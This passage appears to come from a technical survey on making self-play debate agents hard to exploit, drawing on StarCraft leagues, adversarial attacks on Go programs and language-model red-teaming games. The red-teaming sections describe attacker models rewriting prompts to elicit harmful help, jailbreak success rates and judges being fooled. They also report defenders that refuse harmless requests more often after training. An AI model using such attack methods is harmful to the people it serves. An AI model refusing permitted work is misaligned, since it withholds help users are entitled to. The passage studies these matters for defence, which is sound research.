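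Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each use of human data in the same simplified setup as before:

| Human data used | Elo |
|---|---|
| none | 149 |
| imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| the same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| the same, with rewards for human openings | 1,540 |

The KL penalty added 380 Elo points, more than the 284 from both kinds of exploiter together. The self-play run in the earlier comparison apparently kept this penalty and the rewards for human openings, so its Elo of 1,519 doesn't show how well self-play would do without them.

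The exploiters also depend on the imitation model, because they are reset to it. An exploiter then has to catch up with the current main agent before it can expose any weaknesses, and this becomes harder as the main agent improves.

### A league with less computing power

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem at Tencent, in a rebuild of AlphaStar's league for one race. The league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, and it processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few types of units.

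AlphaStar's main exploiters could train for about a day before a reset. The same number of steps would have taken Han and colleagues more than ten days. When they shortened the training periods, the exploiters became too weak to catch up with a main agent that never reset. Their imitation model was also weaker than AlphaStar's. They made several changes:

- Some exploiters started from one of six models, each fine-tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.
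- Exploiters could continue from an earlier exploiter that still won 20 to 50% of games against the main agent. They returned to the imitation model only if no such exploiter was available.
- The main agent learned a few hand-written rules, such as which building to construct after seeing an enemy air unit.
- Late in training, a KL penalty held agents close to their own version from about 12 hours earlier. DeepNash's moving reference works in a similar way.

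In week-long tests, the new exploiters clearly raised the main agents' RPP against the rebuilt AlphaStar league. The hand-written rules added little, but the moving reference brought another large gain. After 57 days of training, the main agent won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked human players.

A larger league doesn't guarantee variety either. When Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's published games, its agent for the Zerg race seemed to build the same four types of military unit in every game against another Zerg player.

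### Weaknesses under repeated play

AlphaStar's rating came from games on the public StarCraft server against opponents who didn't know whom they faced. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". An opponent who plays the same agent many times can look for a weakness and keep using it, as a best-responding debater would. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player who had faced an earlier version, said he could still spot some of the final system's weaknesses.

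Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that strong human players easily beat AlphaStar in the published games with a "cannon rush", an uncommon early attack with defensive towers, partly because AlphaStar rarely scouted. When the team reimplemented AlphaStar's league, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suspected that searching the whole space of strategies becomes too hard once the main agent is strong.

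Their system, ROA-Star (2023), therefore gives most exploiters a specific strategy to practise until the next reset. At each reset, an exploiter becomes one of the following:

- an *exploitative* exploiter (30% of resets), which starts from the main agent's latest weights and refines one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often;
- an *explorative* exploiter (50%), which starts from the imitation model and learns a strategy that the main agent executes poorly;
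- an ordinary AlphaStar exploiter (20%).

In debate, a prompt that assigns an exploiter a style of argument could serve the same purpose.

ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and rewards them for useful scouting. Huang and colleagues tested these changes separately by playing main agents against one another after five days of training. The table gives each agent's win rate against its hardest opponent.

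| Training method | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar (reimplemented) | 6% |
| with randomly assigned exploiter strategies | 12% |
| with opponent prediction and scouting rewards | 19% |
| with exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star (new exploiters, prediction and scouting) | 50% |

Assigning strategies at random helped, and choosing them deliberately helped more. But much of the final gain came from combining the exploiters with opponent prediction. Opponent prediction would probably matter less in debate, because debaters can read everything their opponents have said. After ten days, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against each checkpoint in both leagues, while the reimplemented AlphaStar's lowest win rate was 1%. ROA-Star's relative population performance (RPP) against the AlphaStar league was 78%.

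Huang and colleagues then ran a test that AlphaStar's public games lacked, in which three professional players each played ROA-Star 20 times, in two sessions a week apart, and could study replays between games. The researchers encouraged the players to look for weaknesses, and two players chose to be paid more for each win. ROA-Star started ahead against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It finished 12–8 against one and 10–10 against the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. Twenty games per player are too few to show whether its win rate would have kept falling.

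## Measuring how exploitable a trained debater is

The professionals who tested ROA-Star had 20 games each to find a weakness. A trained attacker can play many thousands of games against a frozen opponent, so it searches more thoroughly, but it can still miss weaknesses. Only an exact calculation could rule out weaknesses, and debate is far too large a game to calculate exactly.

### Exact values for card games, lower bounds for debate

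In a small card game, a computer can calculate the best response to a frozen player. At each point, it works out how likely each of the frozen player's possible hands is, given that player's moves so far. It then works backwards from the end of the game to pick the attacker's best move in every situation. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) finds exact best responses by linear programming instead. Timbers and colleagues report that computing a best response takes 30 microseconds in six-card Leduc hold'em.

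However, the calculation has to cover the whole game. It is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and out of reach for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. Debate is larger still. A model that builds its statements from a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible statements of 100 fragments, even before counting the opponent's replies. The judge would also have to give a verdict on each finished debate, since no rule of the game determines who won.

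But once one player is frozen, training the other is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. A developer can therefore train an attacker and use its win rate in place of the best response's. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response does at least as well as any trained attacker. A result of 11 points means that exploitability is at least 11 points, and a result of zero doesn't rule out that another attacker could find an exploit.

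The gap between the bound and the true value can be small. In Timbers and colleagues' tests, neural-network attackers recovered 94 to 97% of the exact exploitability in Liar's Dice and 86 to 93% in Leduc. However, both frozen players were weak, since one moved at random and the other was even more exploitable than the random player.

In chess, the same method beat an early checkpoint of an AlphaZero-style agent but not later ones. The attacker's failure is poor evidence that the later agents were hard to exploit, since even the strongest couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker, which started from random weights, never won and so had nothing to learn from.

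### Training attackers against a frozen debater

For proposer–critic debate, the measurement could go as follows:

1. Freeze the proposer, the critic and the judge, including their prompts and sampling settings.
2. Divide the questions into three sets: one for training attackers, one for choosing among them and one for the final test.
3. Train new critics against the frozen proposer, with the frozen judge's verdict as the reward.
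4. Train new proposers against the frozen critic in the same way.
5. Save every attacker at several points in its training and measure its win rate on the second set.
6. For each role, pick the attacker with the best win rate and measure it again on the third set.
7. Compute exploitability as half the difference between the new proposer's win rate and the frozen proposer's.

Each role needs its own attacker, because we can infer little about the critic from a weakness in the proposer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used a separate attacker for each seat to test an agent that plays three-player Liar's Poker. The attackers gained less against later checkpoints, which suggests that self-play was making the agent harder to exploit. But the same trend could also appear if the attackers struggled to learn against a stronger opponent.

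Training attackers from several starting points reduces the risk of concluding that a debater is strong when the attacker was just poor. A copy of the frozen critic already wins some debates, so it gets a learning signal immediately, but it may only refine the arguments it already uses. The model from before debate training is weaker but may find a different line of attack, as may a copy prompted to use an unusual style. Running each starting point with several random seeds also helps.

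The attackers should have the same limits on statement length and private reasoning as the debater, and should normally be the same size. A much larger model might win because it is more capable overall, which wouldn't show that the smaller debater had trained badly.

The separate question sets guard against two errors. An attacker may memorise objections to particular solutions in its training questions, which won't help it on other questions. Choosing the best of several attackers also exaggerates its strength, because part of its lead is luck. If five attackers are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, the best of them will look about 2.9 points stronger than it is. Measuring the chosen attacker again on new questions removes this bias.

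### A worked example

Suppose a proposer wins 55% of debates against the critic it trained with. The table gives invented results for new attackers, with each attacker's training compute shown as a share of the compute used to train the proposer and critic.

| Attackers' compute | Frozen proposer against new critic | New proposer against frozen critic | Exploitability, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
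| 1% | 53% | 56% | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 45% | 60% | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 40% | 62% | 11 points |

With the largest budget, the estimate is (62 − 40)/2 = 11 points. A win rate measured on 400 debates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so half the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 95% interval for these attackers' gain is therefore 7.6 to 14.4 points. The debaters' true exploitability could be well above 14.4 points, since a better attacker may exist.

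These errors assume that each of the 400 debates was on a different question. If the developer ran four debates on each of 100 questions and the results hardly varied within a question, the error on each win rate would be nearly 5 points.

The 55% doesn't enter the calculation. It also isn't a reliable baseline for comparing the two sides, because equilibrium play might not give proposers 55%. Measured from that baseline, the new critic gained 15 points and the new proposer only 7, which makes the frozen proposer look like the weaker side. But if these attackers were true best responses and equilibrium play gave proposers 45%, the frozen proposer would be only 5 points exploitable and the frozen critic 17.

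The compute budget matters as much as the final figure. In the table, quadrupling the compute between the second and third rows still added 3.5 points, so attackers with a larger budget would probably find more. A curve that levels off is more reassuring, although it may only mean that the attackers are stuck.

How quickly the curve rises also indicates how hard the debater is to exploit. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is much harder to exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) turns this difficulty into a measure called *training-compute robustness*, the least compute needed to produce an attacker with a given win rate. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on it, because somebody might find an attack that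 needs less compute.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The best evidence that such tests are necessary comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of it. The attackers started from random weights and played increasingly strong opponents, first KataGo's old checkpoints and then its latest version with more and more search. They could query KataGo's network while planning moves but couldn't see its weights.

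The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass and end the game too early. After a hand-written rule against early passing was added to KataGo, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the protected version of KataGo. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. They estimated that training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later put the figure at 10%.

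Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting mistakes that people don't make rather than by playing better Go. One member of the team learned the ring attack from game records and used it without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

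Go is a favourable setting for self-play because the rules decide the winner, legal moves are few, and both players see the whole board. Self-play still left a weakness that an attacker could find with a tenth of the compute. Debate has a far larger choice of moves and a fallible judge, so a developer has little reason to assume that self-play alone will remove every weakness. However, Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

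### Defences that stopped only known attacks

Tseng and colleagues examined three ways of making Go programs more robust. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, well under 1% of self-play games start from positions that occur in the ring attack. In the second, they trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability.

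New attackers beat all three. The table gives their training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Defence | Attacker's compute | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| ring positions in training | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| ring positions in training | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| nine rounds, final attacker of the series | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
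| nine rounds, final attacker of the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| transformer network | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The last attacker's share is high because the transformer program had trained for less than 2% of the GPU time used to train a recent KataGo.

With enough search, the defender from the ninth round lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already played. But a separately trained attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, still beat it in 81% of games. The training helped somewhat, since that attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender used 4,096 search steps.

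Three of the intermediate defenders had looked much safer than the others, but the final attacker beat them as well. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A developer who had stopped after one of those rounds would have reported low exploitability for a defender that was no more robust than those from neighbouring rounds.

The nine-round defence resembles a league with one main agent and one exploiter, except that the exploiter never resets. Each attacker continued training from the previous one, and all of them used variants of the ring attack. One attacker that restarted from an early checkpoint found a different weakness in a KataGo version that had trained on ring positions. Restarting doesn't guarantee a different attack, though, since the separately trained attacker in the table also learned a ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest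 that PSRO or DeepNash's method might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, but they tested neither. Compute limited their own approach, because finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

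### Cheaper proxies

#### Ratings from a round-robin

Training attackers takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to let saved checkpoints play one another and compute Elo ratings, but these ratings depend on which strategies the checkpoints play. Suppose ten checkpoints play Evidence and one plays Overload. The Overload debater wins 60% of its debates against each of the others and is rated about 70 Elo points above them, even though it is exploitable by 30 percentage points and they are exploitable by 10. If the other ten played Rebuttal instead, it would rank last, about 240 Elo points below them.

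This happens in practice too. KataGo's 2022 version beat the defender from the nine rounds in 66% of games, so a match between them would rank the defender lower. But the defender can beat the original ring attacker, which wins 97% of games against the 2022 version. The three programs form a cycle, and the 2022 version has a weakness that is easier to exploit than the defender's, despite its higher rating.

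Playing against a near-perfect opponent doesn't measure exploitability, because equilibrium play isn't designed to punish mistakes. Timbers and colleagues matched a weak Leduc poker player against a near-equilibrium strategy, which won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

Round-robins can also take many debates. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 games per pairing as an example of what reliable payoff estimates need. At that rate, a round-robin among ten checkpoints would take 45,000 debates, and the developer would still learn nothing about attacks outside the pool.

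#### Win rates against past versions

Testing a debater against its old checkpoints is a good way to detect forgetting. If it now loses to a version it used to beat, its training is probably cycling. But a good result shows only that it can handle opponents it has already met, as the nine-round defender could. Fixed sets of outside opponents have a similar limit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that they can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' peculiar flaws while remaining exploitable themselves.

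#### Best-of-N attackers

A best-of-N attacker tries to win but needs no training. At each turn, a model writes *N* candidate statements, a scoring model or the judge rates them, and the attacker uses the highest-rated one. A developer can run this test in an afternoon, while fully measuring the same debater's exploitability might take weeks of training.

A best-of-*N* attacker is limited by the model that writes its candidates. Choosing among *N* candidates can make any given statement at most *N* times as probable. If the model attempts a successful line of attack in one of 10,000 samples, an attacker that chooses among 64 candidates will use it in at most 0.64% of cases. Training can raise that probability much further, because each success makes the next one more likely.

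Scoring one statement at a time can also miss attacks that take several turns. In games that KataGo lost to the ring attack, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A shallow search that relied on a similar evaluation would have rejected the attacker's winning moves. Running the debate to its end from each candidate statement avoids this problem but takes much more compute.

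A poker test compared a trained attacker with local best response, a shallow search that takes little compute and scores positions by a hand-made rule. The table gives the share of each frozen player's known exploitability that each attacker found.

| Frozen player | Local best response | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| always folds | 99.7% | 100% |
| always calls | 99.1% | 69% |
| moves at random | 64.6% | 98.9% |

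The low-compute method did better against the player who always calls because its rule assumes that behaviour. Against random play, where winning takes more planning, it missed a third of the possible gain. Since each attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability, a developer can run both and keep the higher result. If a best-of-N attack succeeds, that is real evidence of a weakness, but failure is only weak evidence that the debater is strong.

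*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another method that needs no training. It searches for game settings in which an agent plays badly. With debaters, one could search for questions or opening statements that lead to bad replies. This would help find faults, but it wouldn't measure exploitability unless an opponent could steer debates into those situations.

### Weak opponents and fooled judges

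An attacker can win because the frozen debater argues badly or because the judge accepts bad arguments. Both count towards exploitability, which is measured from the judge's verdicts whether or not they are correct, but they need different fixes. In a simpler case from Go, Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat a strong agent by leaving captured stones on the board that human players would have removed before counting. Under human scoring, the agent would have won those games.

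The developer can separate the two causes by measuring exploitability on questions with known answers and comparing the verdicts with the truth. The table shows two ways the new critic could have cut the proposer's win rate from 55% to 40% if 240 of the proposer's 400 solutions are correct.

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's win rate | Correct verdicts |
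|---|---|---|---|---|
| training critic | 160 of 240 | 60 of 160 | 55% | 65% |
| new critic, case A | 152 of 240 | 8 of 160 | 40% | 76% |
| new critic, case B | 100 of 240 | 60 of 160 | 40% | 50% |

In case A, the new critic finds flaws that the training critic missed. The judge had been accepting wrong solutions from the proposer, and further training against better critics should help. In case B, the new critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, and training more critics like it would make the verdicts worse.

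Case B still leaves open whether the judge or the proposer is at fault. Perhaps the critic's objection had an obvious answer that the proposer failed to give. Showing the same transcript to a stronger judge can help. If the stronger judge reaches the right verdict, the transcript probably contained enough information and the original judge misread it. If it also gets the verdict wrong, the proposer may have left out something essential. In formats where the proposer can't reply, the rules may be the cause.

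Disagreement between the first judge and a second one has to be compared with a baseline, however. The attacker trained to win over the first judge, so the second will almost always be harder to win over, and the two will also disagree about ordinary debates. The comparison should measure how much more often they disagree about the attacker's debates. Judges that are similar models may share a weakness and agree on the wrong verdict, so some transcripts should go to people or to a check that doesn't depend on persuasion, such as running the code under discussion.

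The developer can also test the attacker against other opponents. Wang and colleagues knew their attackers exploited something specific to KataGo because amateurs could beat the attackers. Likewise, if a new critic defeats only the frozen proposer, the weakness is probably in that proposer. If the critic also defeats unrelated proposers whose solutions are correct, the weakness is more likely in the judge.

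### An opponent fitted to language models' choices

Some games are so simple that finding the best response takes no training. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) used one such game, matching pennies with unequal prizes, to measure how exploitable six language models are. The row player wins if the two choices match, and the column player wins if they differ.

Foster multiplied the row player's prize for one of the two matches by 2, 4 or 8 and left the column player's prizes unchanged. At equilibrium, the row player still chooses each action half the time, because its mixture has to make the column player indifferent between its two actions. But the column player chooses the action that allows the large prize only 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of the time.

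Each model answered every version of the prompt many times in separate conversations. Foster then randomly split the replies to each version in half, used one half to pick the opponent's most profitable action, and calculated that action's earnings against the other half. The split keeps chance patterns in the replies from inflating the earnings. If a model chose by tossing a fair coin and the opponent saw five replies, the opponent's chosen action would win 69% of those five on average, but only 50% of new ones.

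The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium earnings, with 95% confidence intervals. These figures don't convert into win-rate points. In the last column, the models could ask for a random number before choosing.

| Model | Without random numbers | With random numbers available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
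| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

Without random numbers, every model was clearly exploitable. Many replies worked out the equilibrium mixture correctly and then argued for one action. With the smallest prize, where neither action had an advantage, Gemma 4 as row player chose the first action in the list in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had reversed the list in half the prompts, Gemma 4 chose each action exactly half the time overall, but an opponent who saw the prompt could predict every choice. Similarly, a debater's styles could look well mixed overall even if an opponent could predict the style from the question.

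The random numbers helped the models that used them. In a separate task where the models were given the probabilities to use, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to at most 3. But in the game, Gemma 4 drew a number in only 7% of decisions with the two larger prizes, and its play there hardly changed.

The opponent showed no gain against Haiku and Luna with random numbers, but this is again only a lower bound on how exploitable they are, because the opponent had just five of their replies per prompt to learn from. Foster calculates that an opponent that knew exactly how they tend to reply might still gain up to 14% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

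If a debater's equilibrium strategy is a mixture, these results favour using an ordinary random number generator to pick the checkpoint or style before each debate. Telling the model to vary its style would leave the random choice to the model, and the tested models were bad at making such choices. Foster didn't train any of them on the game, so debate training might still teach a model to vary its arguments less predictably.

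## What changes when the players are language models

AlphaStar and DeepNash were each built for a single game whose rules decide the winner. A language-model debater starts with most of the skills it needs and can switch roles when given a different prompt. Another model usually decides whether it wins. These differences affect which parts of the earlier training methods a developer can reuse.

Most of the evidence comes from games other than debate, particularly red teaming, where an attacker model writes prompts meant to get harmful help from a defender model. Like proposer–critic debate, red teaming gives the two players different roles and usually uses a model as judge.

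### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, has five steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise. It rewrites the prompt so that a defender may mistake one kind for the other.
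2. The defender, which has the same weights but a different role prompt, replies. Neither side sees the other's private reasoning.
3. A classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The defender gains reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a bonus for keeping the seed's intent.
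5. The model learns from both sides, with advantages normalised separately for each role. Liu and colleagues found this critical when one model learns from opposite rewards.

They also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward model. The proof uses a simplified zero-sum game in which unsafe replies score below zero and refusals score zero. Because the defender can always refuse, its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could gain by always sending that prompt, so the players wouldn't be at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium or cover the judge's mistakes.

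The table shows how often adversarial prompts drew harmful replies from Qwen2.5-14B. The "defender only" version was trained against a fixed set of prompts. For both trained versions, training also included ordinary requests to preserve conversational quality.

| Benchmark | Before training | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
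| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Training against a changing opponent made attacks less successful, but it did not reach the theorem's equilibrium, in which no prompt would succeed. PAIR, an automated attack that repeatedly refines a single prompt, succeeded in 10.8% of cases, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, succeeded in 66%, down from 76%, though the training game had only one turn per side. Other models judged these attacks, so some of the successes may reflect disagreement between judges.

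### Two objections to Self-RedTeam

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the theorem also allows a useless defender. A defender that refuses everything always scores zero. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply can score above zero, the defender can't gain by answering, so the two are at equilibrium. An ideal defender, which helps whenever it safely can, also scores zero against this attacker, so the equilibrium condition alone can't distinguish the ideal defender from the useless one.

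The objection is weaker against the actual training, because Self-RedTeam penalises refusing harmless prompts and half of its seeds are harmless. Models still refused too often in some runs. In a version without private reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 93.6% for the full method and 98.4% before training.

Debate could have a similar problem. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same average result. If a proposer could reach equilibrium either with useful answers or with vague ones that no critic can fault, its win rate wouldn't show which it had learned.

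The second objection is that shared weights couple the two roles. Let *g*_D be the update that makes the defender's replies better, and *g*_A the update that makes the attacker's prompts better. After a small step of size η along *g*_D, the attacker's expected reward changes by approximately

$$\eta\left(g_A\cdot g_D-\lVert g_D\rVert^2\right)$$

The second term is present even when the attacker and defender have separate weights, because a better defender is harder to attack. The first term, which La Malfa and colleagues focus on, exists only when the two roles share weights. If it is negative, training the defender also makes the model a worse attacker, and the defender then faces weaker attacks. The formula doesn't determine the sign or size of this term, and different role prompts may keep the two roles' updates largely separate. In debate, the term could be positive, since a model that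 learns to find flaws may also write better solutions.

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the base model's weights and trains a separate *adapter* for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The table gives their attack success rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5. These rates come from a different evaluation than those in the previous table, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

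| Model and benchmark | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B, HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 7B, HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| 14B, HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

Separate adapters were clearly better at 3B, but results were mixed at 7B and mostly worse at 14B. The comparison also mixes the effect of separation with the effect of training fewer weights, because Self-RedTeam trains all the weights while the adapters add only about 1 to 3%. Full retraining may harm a small model more. Self-RedTeam lowered the 3B model's average score on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, whereas the adapters left it almost unchanged.

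There is better evidence that separation produces stronger attackers. Against the original 3B model, the adapter-trained attacker succeeded in 35% of cases and Self-RedTeam's in 18%. At 7B, the figures were 24% and 9%. When each method's attacker faced the other's defender, the adapter-trained attackers succeeded in 17 to 18% of cases and Self-RedTeam's in 6%. Each test used 100 prompts. But at 7B, the stronger attacker didn't reliably produce a stronger defender.

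#### When the two updates cancel

Shared training cancels out completely under one design, which Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model writes a single output, and the developer scores it once for each player. One player's reward is *r* and the other's is −*r*, and both enter the same group for normalisation. The group's average reward is zero, so the advantages are *r*/σ and −*r*/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. Both advantages multiply the gradient of the same text, so their contributions to the update cancel for every sample. A KL penalty could still move the model, but only toward its reference model.

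Nie and colleagues point out that this result doesn't apply to self-play between separate copies. In the self-play update described earlier, each side's advantage affects only its own words. A developer could cause the cancellation by sampling a whole debate as one output and applying both debaters' rewards to every word. Using separate averages for the two roles wouldn't prevent this, because the advantages would still be equal and opposite.

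### Whether the game should stay zero-sum

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use separate attacker and defender models and drop the zero-sum reward. They argue that a zero-sum attacker has too easy a task, since it wins whenever it makes the defender produce gibberish. In their game, AdvGame, the attacker gains if the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it isn't rewarded for gibberish, which does neither.

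AdvGame's judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. Each player generates its training text with a moving average of its weights. This is meant to approximate Nash-MD's blend of current and reference policies, although averaging weights is not the same as averaging strategies.

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against another copy of the same model. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 31.6% to 4.7%, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. For Llama 3.1 8B, attack success on HarmBench fell from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the model then answered only 69.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%. Some of its apparent safety may therefore come from refusing or deflecting more.

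The team also changed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives attack success rates for the Qwen defender.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| attacker learns the output format but not how to win | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| latest weights generate the text | 19.9% | 49.5% |

Training the attacker helped, but the judge's format and the moving average made more difference. The last row doesn't prove that a slowly changing opponent is why the moving average helped, because the moving average also generates the learner's own training text.

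None of these rows isolates the effect of the non-zero-sum reward. The nearest comparison is a version of AdvGame that uses scored replies and a training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. Its attack success rate was 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, against 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But the two differ in both the reward and the separation of weights, so either could explain the lower rates.

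Zero-sum play can also go wrong when the reward model has a weakness. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B write instructions as a challenger and answer them as a solver. The challenger gained reward when the solver's answers scored badly. Some experiments degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, for example, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not this helped. Kuba and colleagues then added a quality score to both players' rewards, after which training could continue more or less indefinitely.

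On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the zero-sum version won 40.1% of comparisons with the original model. The version with the quality score won 40.6%, so the score made little difference here, though it prevented some runs from degenerating. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions reached 40.9%. These figures count ties separately, so the original model would win about a third of comparisons with itself.

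In debate, such a score gives both debaters a shared interest, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid because it could lead to collusion. Robinson's theorem and the guarantee of a fixed game value also apply only to zero-sum games. A developer who worries about nonsense could instead add a KL penalty or have the judge reject unintelligible statements.

These red-teaming games may also be easier to solve than debate. The defender sees the attacker's whole prompt before it replies, so its best reply to that prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. Paulus and colleagues use this to argue that their game, with its KL penalties, has a unique equilibrium. A critic that speaks last has the same advantage, but debaters who open at the same time don't. Success at red teaming is therefore weak evidence that self-play would avoid cycles among debaters.

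### Games with a reliable winner

Other work avoids the judge problem by using games in which a program can determine the winner. In SPIRAL (2025), one language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 games that a language model wrote within fixed templates. The automated checks on these games include having a second model implement the same rules independently. The opponent in training is always a copy of the current model.

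Li and colleagues first trained each learner to imitate games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself, then trained it by self-play. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and to 64.9% after self-play. With only SPIRAL's three games and its method of estimating advantages, the scores were 60.6% after imitation and 62.5% after self-play. Across four models, self-play on the larger collection of games added 0.3 to 2.8 points, so most of the gain usually came from imitation. These benchmarks measure reasoning, so they don't show how exploitable the players are.

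The same work offers a practical lesson for debate about baselines, the average rewards that training subtracts to reduce noise. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and seat, but with hundreds of game variants, each average rests on few recent results. Li and colleagues use

$$b=\frac{K\bar y+\kappa m}{K+\kappa}$$

where *ȳ* is the average result of the other *K* plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch, *m* is a prediction based on earlier batches, and κ sets the weight of that prediction. With self-play on the full collection of games, this baseline took Qwen3-4B-Base to 64.9%, while SPIRAL's reached 62.7%.

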